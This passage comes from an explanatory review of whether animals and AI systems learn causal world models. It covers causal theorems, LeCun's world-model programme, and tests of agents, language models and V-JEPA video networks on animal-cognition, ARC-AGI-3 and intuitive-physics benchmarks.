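The onlooker can now work out how often the light comes on by itself, because 0.135 = 0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) gives x = 0.1. Forcing the tone on does not change the switching point, so the tone does not bring food. An agent that had stored only the link between tone and food would expect food with probability 0.475 after a forced tone, and would switch to betting on food at r = 0.048. If r were 0.2, it would bet on food and be right only 31% of the time.

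An agent that is only nearly optimal switches at slightly wrong points, so the onlooker's model is slightly wrong too. Richens and Everitt proved that for small δ the errors grow in proportion to δ, and that the recovered model may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that someone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find low-regret choices. They tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments.

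Together, this result and the causal hierarchy theorem give the strongest version of the argument. An agent that adapts to nearly any change must know the causal model. A learner that has only watched, and assumes nothing about causes, cannot know that model, so it cannot adapt that broadly. But animals meet neither condition, because they act and they inherit assumptions. A network trained on video meets only the first, because its designers always build in some assumptions.

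The theorem also requires an agent to cope with interventions on every variable that affects its payoff, which no animal has been shown to do. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to have some causal knowledge, but less. A dog might then know something about doors and nothing about tubes. Their result doesn't imply that the agent contains anything like a diagram of causes. Its choices across all possible interventions carry the same information as the causal model, but a defender of association could say that the agent has simply learned the right response to each intervention.

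Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's choices don't affect the environment, which is true of bets but not of most things animals do. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose choices do affect the environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent can reach many different goals that take several steps, its choices contain a model that predicts what its actions will do.

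### LeCun's house cat

LeCun agrees that animals have models of the world and that language models do not, but he believes that machines can learn such models. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes a comparison he made in February 2024. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in all. The largest language models had about as many adjustable numbers, so LeCun concluded that something other than size was missing. The linguist Mark Liberman objected that a connection between neurons is far more complicated than one number in a network, so the sizes may not be comparable.

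LeCun was still comparing machines with animals in 2026. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in Paris in which he said that no machine could do what a house cat does, and pointed to the absence of household robots and fully self-driving cars. By then he had left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to work on world models. By his definition in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), a world model must predict the state that will follow an imagined action. In Pearl's notation this is P(next state | current state, do(action)), so LeCun is asking for predictions at Pearl's second level.

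LeCun objects to training on text and to predicting tokens, the small pieces into which language models divide text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera turns to show a new part of a room, a network that has to predict every pixel can only produce a blurred average. He proposes that the network instead turn each scene into an abstract summary and predict the next summary, leaving out details no one could foresee, such as where each drop lands when a bottle breaks.

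LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. He estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes. Four years at eleven waking hours a day is about 58 million seconds, so the estimate implies roughly 1.7 million bytes a second. He accepts that much of this is repetition but thinks the repetition teaches the child how things move and fall. The number of bytes can't be the whole explanation, though, because children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still learn how objects behave, partly by handling them.

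The work LeCun directed at Meta combined learning from watching with learning from acting. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of V-JEPA 2, a network that his group trained in 2025 on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the results of a robot's movements. Using its predictions, robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data could pick up objects and put them down. This is good evidence that a learner can get much of what it needs for simple actions from watching. But the network learned the link between commands and movements from the 62 hours of robot video, so the result doesn't show that watching alone is enough.

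Jean Ponce, a computer scientist in Paris, thinks it is important to look beyond language models, but he says in *Are World Models set to transform AI?* that "only time will tell" whether world models live up to their promise. Before they have watched anything disappear, chicks seem to expect hidden objects to stay put, which is a problem for LeCun's picture of animals. It is less of a problem for his machines, which could learn from video what a chick inherits.

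### Learning by acting

Lange and Kording think that causal knowledge is useful only because animals and people act. Someone who sees that a light is on whenever a switch is down can't be sure that the switch controls the light, since another person might be controlling both. Flipping the switch oneself settles the question, because the exact moment of the flip is close to random. If the light changes at once, a timer or a hidden person is an unlikely explanation. Most theories of causal learning deal with the harder problem of learning from observation, which an agent in a house or a field can often avoid.

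But an agent can't try everything, and some mistakes are serious. Lange and Kording note that people can predict the results of events they have never seen. Someone who imagines a balloon landing on a porcupine expects it to pop, because quills resemble needles and needles pop balloons. Lange and Kording want machines to build causal models on the spot in this way, from general knowledge about kinds of things. They don't require the model to be exact, only good enough for the purposes of an agent with limited time and memory. Many animals do well with very simple models. This fits the dogs, which seem to know more about openings they push through than about tubes they have no reason to care about.

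Neither theorem settles what a learner can get from data that include its own actions. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning about causes by pressing the button, because a learner that does so already has data from the second level. Its presses show what the tone does to the food, though they may not show what some other action would do, or what would have happened on an earlier occasion. Richens and Everitt proved what an adaptable agent must know, but not that any kind of training will teach it. They point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, and that even if they do, a simple reward may not be enough. Neither theorem gives the number of actions a learner needs, so only experiments can show whether 62 hours of robot video would be enough for tasks very different from those in the videos.

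## Machines given the tests used on animals, 2019 to 2026

Psychologists design tests with cups, screens and mazes so that competing explanations of an animal's behaviour predict different choices. Since 2019 researchers have built similar tests for machines, first in a simulated arena and later in mazes drawn with text characters.

In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) wanted to give machines the tests used on animals because they distrusted the usual way of measuring progress with games. Programs had beaten the best people at chess and Go, but their makers usually trained and tested a program on the same game, or on slight variations of it, so a high score was poor evidence that the program could generalise. Psychologists, by contrast, usually want to know what an animal does the first time it meets an apparatus, and they treat earlier practice on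 a similar one as a flaw in the experiment.

### A virtual arena

The Animal-AI arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side, with simulated physics. A program, called the agent, controls a ball one unit across. At each step it receives the ball's speed and a picture from one camera. It can push the ball forwards or backwards, turn it left or right, or do nothing. The experimenter adds walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to the arena.

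Green spheres represent food, and touching one gives the agent a reward and ends the attempt. The agent also loses 1/T in reward at each step, where T is the number of steps allowed. With T = 250, an agent that takes 100 steps to reach a sphere worth 1 finishes with 1 − 100/250 = 0.6.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe a later version of the arena. It comes with 900 tasks adapted from research on animals, which test spatial reasoning, working memory, a sense of number and tool use. A separate collection has more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence. One hidden-object task goes like this:

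1. The agent appears in the arena but cannot move. Its camera shows a blue wall and a green sphere.
2. The sphere drops behind the wall and vanishes from the picture.
3. The agent can move again. The picture now shows the wall and the floor, but no sphere.
4. The agent has to go round the wall, losing a little reward at each step.
5. It finds the sphere, touches it and collects the reward.

An agent that responds only to the current picture cannot tell where to go at the third step, because the picture would look the same if there had never been a sphere. Holding the agent still while the sphere falls prevents it from heading for the sphere and continuing in that direction after it disappears. But an agent could still succeed by remembering where the green patch disappeared and going there, as a dog or a chick might, so the task tests memory for a place rather than knowledge of causes.

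Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent may remember the sphere but be unable to steer round a wall. Unlike animals, agents may start out unable to avoid obstacles or push things, so Beyret and colleagues gave researchers a training area where agents could first learn these skills.

### Agents trained by reward

Beyret's group used the arena for a 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Entrants could train their agents on any arrangement of objects, but the organisers kept the tests secret until the end.

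In 2022 Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 programs. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did much better at making detours, finding food by elimination and finding hidden objects, and they also beat the two best entries from the competition. Both groups did badly at using tools. Children of that age use tools every day, so their low scores probably reflect the simulated tools more than the children's ability.

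In 2024, Voudouris and colleagues looked more closely at object permanence in two well-known kinds of program that learn by trial and reward, PPO and Dreamer-v3. PPO makes a choice more likely when it has turned out better than expected. Dreamer-v3 also learns a world model and practises inside it. The researchers compared both with children, agents that moved at random and agents that followed fixed rules, and they added control tasks. The children did well throughout. The trained agents had mixed results, and the pattern across the tests and controls gave no evidence of robust object permanence in any of them. Dreamer-v3's result shows that a learned world model does not necessarily keep track of things that are out of sight.

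Also in 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues let language models that accept pictures steer the ball. The models completed some of the tasks without training in the arena, but children did better. These results are out of date, since the language models of late 2026 are several generations newer.

### Language models in rodent mazes

In 2025 Ramakrishnan and colleagues published SPACE, a set of tests based on research into how people and animals find their way. The tasks included retracing a route and finding a shortcut, an ability that led psychologists to credit rats with mental maps. The leading models of the time performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition.

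In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) reports much better results from newer models on nine tests that researchers use with rats and mice. A program draws each apparatus in text characters, with # for a wall and an arrow for the animal. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay where it is. Its instructions are the same for every test and do not mention the goal, so it has to work out what to do from the rewards. It can also leave itself notes of up to 500 characters.

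| Agent | Average success over the nine tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rats and mice (estimate) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model with publicly released weights | 68.0% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| Q-learning | 31.2% |

Q-learning learns the value of actions from rewards, much like the rule that Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda applied to animals. Bugaud's version also kept a map of the moves it had tried, so it could return to a goal it had already found. It succeeded on 98% of trials in a chamber where pressing the right lever brings food, and on every trial in a box where it had to cross to the other side to avoid a shock. Learned values are therefore enough for some tests that psychologists have used on rodents for decades. But it scored zero in the mazes that test spatial learning, at least within the trials allowed.

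The language models' scores also varied widely around their averages. The radial arm maze has eight corridors, four of them with food, and the animal must collect all the food without re-entering a corridor. The best model with public weights succeeded on 10% of trials and Opus 4.7 on all of them, while rodents are estimated to succeed on 70%. In the shock-avoidance box, one model with public weights scored 95%, but most of the newest commercial models scored 10–40%.

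In a real Morris water maze, a pool with a hidden platform, a rat has to learn the platform's position from landmarks around the room. Bugaud's drawing marks the platform with a symbol, which gives the answer away, as the people who questioned Clever Hans did. A simple program that looked for the symbol and plotted a path to it succeeded every time. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.7 does better than a rat.

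No rodent has taken these versions of the tests. Bugaud estimated a rodent success rate for each test from published learning curves, which often measured something other than success, such as the length of the rat's path. The 78.9% is the average of those nine estimates, which Bugaud calls order-of-magnitude reference points. The animals had also had between four and thirty training sessions, while the models had none. The 70% estimate for the shock-avoidance box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill. Rats that had not exercised reached about 53%.

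The scoring favours the models as well. Each commercial model in the table took every test with three kinds of drawing: a map from above, a close-up around the animal, and a rough first-person view. It had ten trials with each kind, and only the best of its three scores on a test counted. If a model had an 80% chance of success with every drawing, its best score would average about 90% through luck alone. Bugaud says that counting only the map from above lowers the models' averages by roughly 5 to 15 points. For Opus 4.7 that would mean a score between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent estimate.

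### Finding the rules by acting

Most of the rodent tests measure whether the learner can find a reward or choose the response that brings it. A test of causal learning has to measure whether the learner can work out how something operates and then use that knowledge elsewhere. In 2018 Mark Edmonds and colleagues built one called OpenLock, in which a player moves levers in a virtual room to open a door. In some rooms one lever frees several others, any of which will release the door. In other rooms any of several levers frees the single lever that releases the door. People who had learned an arrangement in simple rooms used it in a more complicated one, but programs trained by trial and reward transferred poorly.

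**ARC-AGI-3**, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this kind of learning in many small games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of the moves it may make, but gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The designers limit the games to basic notions that people share, such as objects and counting, and people can solve all the games.

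The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The method penalises an agent that finds the answer by trying everything.

Models scored poorly at first but improved quickly. The best score the ARC Prize Foundation had verified was 0.51% in March and 7.8% in early July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. By 20 November, the foundation's *Results* listed six entries above 95%, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

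GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% in September, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote out each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning moves. It finished in too few actions to have tried every move in every situation, so it must often have predicted the result of a move it had not made there before. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn a causal model of a small artificial world, and it is stronger than the evidence for dogs from any experiment described in the earlier sections.

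It is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, since the agent acts as well as watches. But it poses a problem for the view that such learning needs inborn knowledge of objects and causes. As far as is publicly known, nobody built such knowledge into these models by hand. They acquired whatever general knowledge they used from training on text and other data, and then from training with rewards.

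Learning a rule from examples seems easier for machines than finding one by acting. The older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show a few solved examples and ask for the solution to a new case, while ARC-AGI-3 requires the solver to find the rules by acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. A solver given examples doesn't have to decide what to try next or remember what earlier attempts showed.

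Much of the improvement on the games came from better ways of doing those two things. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard using a model with released weights, one graphics processor and no internet connection. The system makes a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later.

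### Failures that come from the interface

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) want researchers who test AI to be as cautious as comparative psychologists, and they use dogs to show that a bad test can hide an ability. For instance, the moving container in Gagnon and Doré's test made the dogs' memory for places look worse than it was.

Something similar happened with GPT-5.6's score of 7.8%. A model plays through a program called a harness, which sends it the grid, passes back its move and determines what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep notes it chooses to save. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the harness discarded the rest of the model's reasoning after each action.

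OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping a model's reasoning from move to move and condensing old material when the record grew too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

ARC Prize replied that it uses the same set-up for every company to keep the comparison fair. It now also publishes some results with a "provider adapter", which keeps the reasoning and condenses it as OpenAI proposed. The figures for the two newer models below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize.

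| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%. The two columns would therefore rank the companies differently.

The adapter lets a model keep its own earlier reasoning, much as a rat in an experiment can remember its last turn, but gives it no information about the games. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide to what these models can learn, while the left-hand one is useful for comparing them on equal terms. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than its best score on the standard harness, at maximum effort.

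Other harnesses contribute more than memory. The one built by Zeng and colleagues directs the model to build a causal model and test it. The model writes each game's mechanism as a computer program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it. Zeng and colleagues took the games that scored below 80, reran them at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This inflates the figure somewhat but can't account for most of the 82-point difference. The model could evidently do much more than its score without the harness suggested, though here some of the credit belongs to the people who chose the method.

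CheeseBench scores also vary with the interface. Bugaud tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B under different settings and got average scores from 20% to 57%. The model did best when it could see only its latest observation and action, and worst when it had to choose sixteen moves at once. Telling it to reason step by step lowered its score. Three runs with the same default settings gave 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7%, so some of the variation is noise and only the largest differences between settings are meaningful. Bugaud concludes that the scores describe the model and its interface together, not the model alone.

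### Successes that come from the training data

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of animal experiments, so a model may pass a test because it recognises the apparatus. A model that recognises a T-shaped corridor, for example, may also recall where experimenters usually put the food. CheeseBench makes recognition needlessly easy by telling the model at the start of its instructions that it is in a behavioural experiment. The instructions also give advice that Thorndike's cats did not have, recommending that the model repeat whatever brings a reward, change whatever brings a penalty, keep track of its position and test hypotheses.

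Opus 4.7 did far worse on games it could not have read about. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an article in The Decoder, describes an analysis of 160 runs in the spring of 2026 in which both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.7 scored 86.7% on the rodent tests in CheeseBench, possibly because it was already familiar with them. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are also more complicated than the mazes, and their scoring counts the actions taken, while CheeseBench measures only whether the agent succeeds within a step limit. The difference in scores is therefore a reason to suspect that Opus 4.7 relied on memory in CheeseBench, but it does not prove it.

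ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for its main scores private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. However, the format has been public since March, and a company could train a model on thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness, tested this possibility.

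Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote down the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was to be expected if Anthropic had trained the model on games of the same genre, although the Witness results can't show what training data the company used.

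Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, answered that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it trailed far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less. Both were discussing a model that scored 30%, and the models that have since passed 95% might do better on unfamiliar combinations of rules. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether they do, because Kamradt and Ning disagree about how well success there carries over to other games.

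An experimenter could separate recall from learning by keeping a familiar apparatus and changing its rule. In published experiments with the radial arm maze, a rat that returns to a corridor it has already emptied finds nothing. A reversed version could make food reappear only in corridors the agent had already visited. A model that relied on descriptions of the maze would keep choosing new corridors, while one that learned from its rewards would start going back. CheeseBench has no such reversed test. A model that still avoided visited corridors after dozens of trials would resemble the chicks in Wood's experiment that kept waiting at the wrong screen, except that its expectation would have come from text.

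## Whether models that watch video acquire object permanence, 2022 to 2026

The models that solved the ARC-AGI-3 games had trained on text and could act and see the results, so their success can't show how much a learner can get from watching alone. A more direct test uses a network trained on ordinary video, with no labels and no built-in representation of objects. Researchers show the network possible and impossible events and compare its prediction errors, much as they compare looking times and pupil sizes in dogs.

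The prediction that such a network will fail comes from people who, like Marcus, suspect that a machine needs some representation of objects from the start. It doesn't follow from the causal hierarchy theorem, because a learner can represent a hidden ball as still there without having a causal model.

### PLATO, which starts with objects

An early success seemed to support Marcus. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a DeepMind network. With each frame of video, PLATO receives masks that mark which pixels belong to which object and identify the same object from frame to frame. It learns to compress each object into a short list of numbers and to predict the object's next list from its past and from the other objects.

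The researchers tested five ideas from infant research: that objects persist, are solid, move along continuous paths, keep their shape, and change direction only as inertia allows. They made the impossible videos by cutting two possible ones at a frame they shared and joining the first part of each to the second part of the other. Each set of impossible videos therefore contained the same frames, and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, as the possible ones, so a network could not succeed by spotting a single odd frame or an odd jump between two frames.

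PLATO's error was larger for the impossible videos on all five ideas after training on the equivalent of only 28 hours of visual experience. It also passed other researchers' test set, which contained objects and events that were not in its training data. Matched networks that compressed the whole scene into one list of numbers did no better than chance, even those with more computing capacity than PLATO. The infant psychologist Hespos told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

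This is good evidence that dividing a scene into objects makes the rest easier to learn. But PLATO did not have to work out what counts as one object or match objects from one frame to the next. It was also trained on computer-made videos rather than ordinary ones, and the objects in them were similar to those in the main test.

### How V-JEPA learns and how researchers measure its surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a network that gets no masks of objects. V-JEPA is part of the programme that LeCun led at Meta, and it learns from unlabelled video in four steps:

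1. The training program blanks out parts of a clip.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers.
3. Another network, the predictor, uses these to guess the lists for the missing parts.
4. The program compares the guesses with the lists that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the whole clip, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.

V-JEPA predicts summaries rather than pixels, as LeCun proposed. A slowly updated copy of the encoder helps prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives every scene the same summary and the error drops to zero.

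To measure surprise, the researchers show the trained network the start of a video and have it predict the lists of numbers for the following frames. Surprise is the average distance between the predicted numbers and the ones the encoder computes from the real frames. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the real frames give (0.3, 0.1), the surprise is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25. For each pair of videos, the network scores a point if its surprise is larger for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

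V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer animations in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, as did a network that predicts missing pixels and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. V-JEPA did better than chance even after training on only 128 hours of video, about a week of a person's waking life.

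The model scored lower on two other sets, with 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A smaller version did much better than untrained networks on object permanence in all three sets, but not on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine can learn to understand everyday physics without built-in knowledge of objects.

The model was trained on natural videos from the internet and tested on animations, so the result shows generalisation from one kind of video to another. The 98% is a best case, because the researchers chose, for each property, the length of past video that gave the highest score. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, fixed that length at two frames and tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the later version. The middle-sized network scored 84%, the smaller one 61% and the larger one 54%. They could not explain why the scores differed so much.

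### Harder scenes

Garrido and several of his colleagues also helped to make a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which has realistic scenes with shadows and moving cameras, and keeps objects out of sight for longer. Videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path and either changes direction or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is impossible if a brick is in the way, and is the only possible outcome if there is no brick. A network therefore can't succeed by always treating one kind of movement as odd.

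| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of video | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Each main-set score is the best that model reached over many settings. The held-out set has 344 videos, and guessing on each one separately would usually score between 45% and 55%, so the models were at or close to chance. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* keeps the held-out answers private, which makes them hard to train on. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

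The fall from 98% to 54% suggests that much of V-JEPA's success depended on the simple scenes of the older test. It isn't clear which difference caused the drop, because IntPhys 2 changed the camera, the scenery and how long objects stayed out of sight all at once.

Models that answer in words can also look competent on a badly controlled test. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, showed 112 such models videos in which, for example, someone pours water into a glass of another shape. They asked whether the amount had stayed the same, and added matched videos in which it had changed. Models that did better when the amount had stayed the same tended to do worse when it had changed (a correlation of −0.51), which suggests a habit of answering "the same". Most scored slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, and people scored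 98%. These videos don't test object permanence, because nothing was out of sight, but a model with the same habit would pass a hiding test in which the object was always still there.

### Would a child's view help?

A network trained on internet video might fail because that video differs from what an infant sees. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, and 54% for a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials.

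Su and colleagues argue that more video, or more childlike video, may not be enough. They suggest that children learn physics partly by relating what they see to their own movements, and that machines may need records of actions too. Lange and Kording hold a similar view. The experiment gives this idea little support, because every network scored near chance and the test could not have revealed a modest advantage for any kind of data. The researchers also did not train a network with actions and show that it did better.

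They also point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees. The children were between 6 and 32 months old during the recordings, but Piloto and colleagues cite infants of two and a half months who looked longer when an object seemed to jump from one screen to another. The recordings therefore began after infants would have learned this, if they do learn it.

### Whether the error follows the physics

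A ball that jumps from one place to another breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces a pattern of moving pixels that is rare in video. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a conference presentation from May 2026, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod tried to separate physical impossibility from rarity by flipping videos left to right, flipping them upside down, or playing them backwards. All these changes preserve the statistics of the motion. A mirror image is still physically possible, but an upside-down or reversed video usually isn't if gravity or momentum is involved.

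On GRASP, V-JEPA showed more surprise at videos that were upside down or played backwards but not at mirrored ones, as it should. This is some evidence that a network can learn about gravity from watching video. On IntPhys, its surprise rose only for mirrored videos. That makes the 98% score hard to interpret, because whether a ball rolls left or right should make no difference to a network that had learned physics.

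Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, used a more direct control. They animated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case made it either stop at the level of the platform or keep falling. They then measured the error of V-JEPA 2:

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
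|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, larger error | Impossible, smaller error |
| Opening | Impossible, larger error | Possible, smaller error |

V-JEPA 2's error was larger when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, whether there was a platform or an opening beneath it. An experimenter who had tested only the opening would have concluded that the model had learned that unsupported objects fall, but with the platform it looks as if the model predicts that objects pass through solids. The researchers also tried to identify impossible videos using a single error threshold, but about 69% of the possible videos exceeded it.

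In another of their tests, on a smaller V-JEPA 2, repeating one still frame gave a larger average error than the original moving video. A frozen picture is physically possible, so the error evidently depends on other things besides physics.

A surprise test can show that an event was unexpected but not what the viewer expected, whether the viewer is a network or a dog. The dogs in Völter's experiments gave one further clue by looking at the gap between the walls when the ball should have been there.

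In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared networks' prediction error over the whole picture with their error in the region where each impossible video differed from its possible twin. For one V-JEPA model, tested partway through its training on head-camera video from young children, the two measures led to different answers on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). The model did no better than chance by either measure, with 66 pairs right using the whole picture and 71 using the marked region.

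V-JEPA trained on the recordings that Su's group used scored about 80% on continuous movement when Xu and Cai counted the whole picture, but only 54% when they counted just the region where the violation occurred. Most of its apparent success therefore came from elsewhere in the scene. A larger V-JEPA, trained on two million internet videos, improved from about 68% to 73% when they counted only that region, which is moderately good evidence that natural video taught it something about continuous movement.

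### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

Researchers can look inside a network, which gives them an advantage over people who study dogs. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations at each layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. The classifiers' accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

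Classifiers could recover an object's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the layer where the jump occurred. The features that carry direction in V-JEPA 2 had almost nothing in common with those that separate possible from impossible events, whereas a physics simulator would use one record of an object's direction in every calculation. Joseph and colleagues concluded that the network spreads its physical information across many features instead of storing it in a few reusable variables. Because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, their success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it when it predicts.

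Xie and Alanwar tested a video model for object permanence. They animated a moving ball, removed the band it was travelling through from the encoder's input, and had the predictor fill in the band. They then compared the prediction with the encoder's output for two complete videos, one in which the ball continued and one in which it vanished.

When the ball was hidden, the middle-sized network's answer was closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. Results were somewhat better for stationary balls, averaging 41% of scenes, though copying the last visible frame would have given more than 97%. For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, the encoder's lists still contained enough information to tell what was inside, but the same readout found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes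 after half a second.

Chicks in Wood's experiments stayed near the right screen for most of a minute, and dogs could search correctly after 20 seconds. V-JEPA 2 loses track of a hidden moving object almost at once, even though it scores 84% on IntPhys under the rules these researchers used. However, when they also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the network's original training, the middle-sized version kept track of the ball for about 1.1 seconds. In the main test, a weak trace of the ball also survived in the predictor's output.

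Cosmos, the network that predicts the next piece of video, kept track of a ball in a stationary box for more than two seconds. Both Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 lost track of a ball in a moving box. Many of Miller's dogs solved a similar problem on the rotating beam by following the container.

More training on natural video helped, but the result depended on how the researchers hid parts of the clips. When they hid the same patch in every frame, the network kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but not of a stationary one. When they also used patches that vanished partway through a clip and stayed hidden, the network tended to place the moving ball where it was last visible. So a network can learn some object permanence from video without labels. The choice of what to hide is a built-in assumption, though a much weaker one than PLATO's masks.

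### Teaching permanence with designed examples

Engineers can also make videos to teach a model what it has failed to learn. Xie and Alanwar trained only V-JEPA 2's predictor, for 3,000 steps, on animations of balls going into boxes that later open. The network's output favoured the ball being inside a moving box in at most 5% of scenes before this training and in all of them afterwards. The training and test scenes came from the same animation program, so this is weak evidence of generalisation. With backgrounds from real video, the figure was still 85–97%.

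The same training raised the IntPhys score from 84% to 93%. But training without the boxes raised it to 94%, and training in which objects reappeared at a random position in every frame still raised it to 89%. A network can hardly learn that objects persist from scenes in which they move at random, so for these networks at least, a higher IntPhys score is not evidence of more object permanence.

The original network failed when a real hand closed over a coin, and its encoder lost most of the information about the coin. After the network, including its encoder, was trained on clips of hands, it could usually tell a hand holding a coin from an empty one, even with people it had not seen before, though only a few clips tested this. After this training, its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

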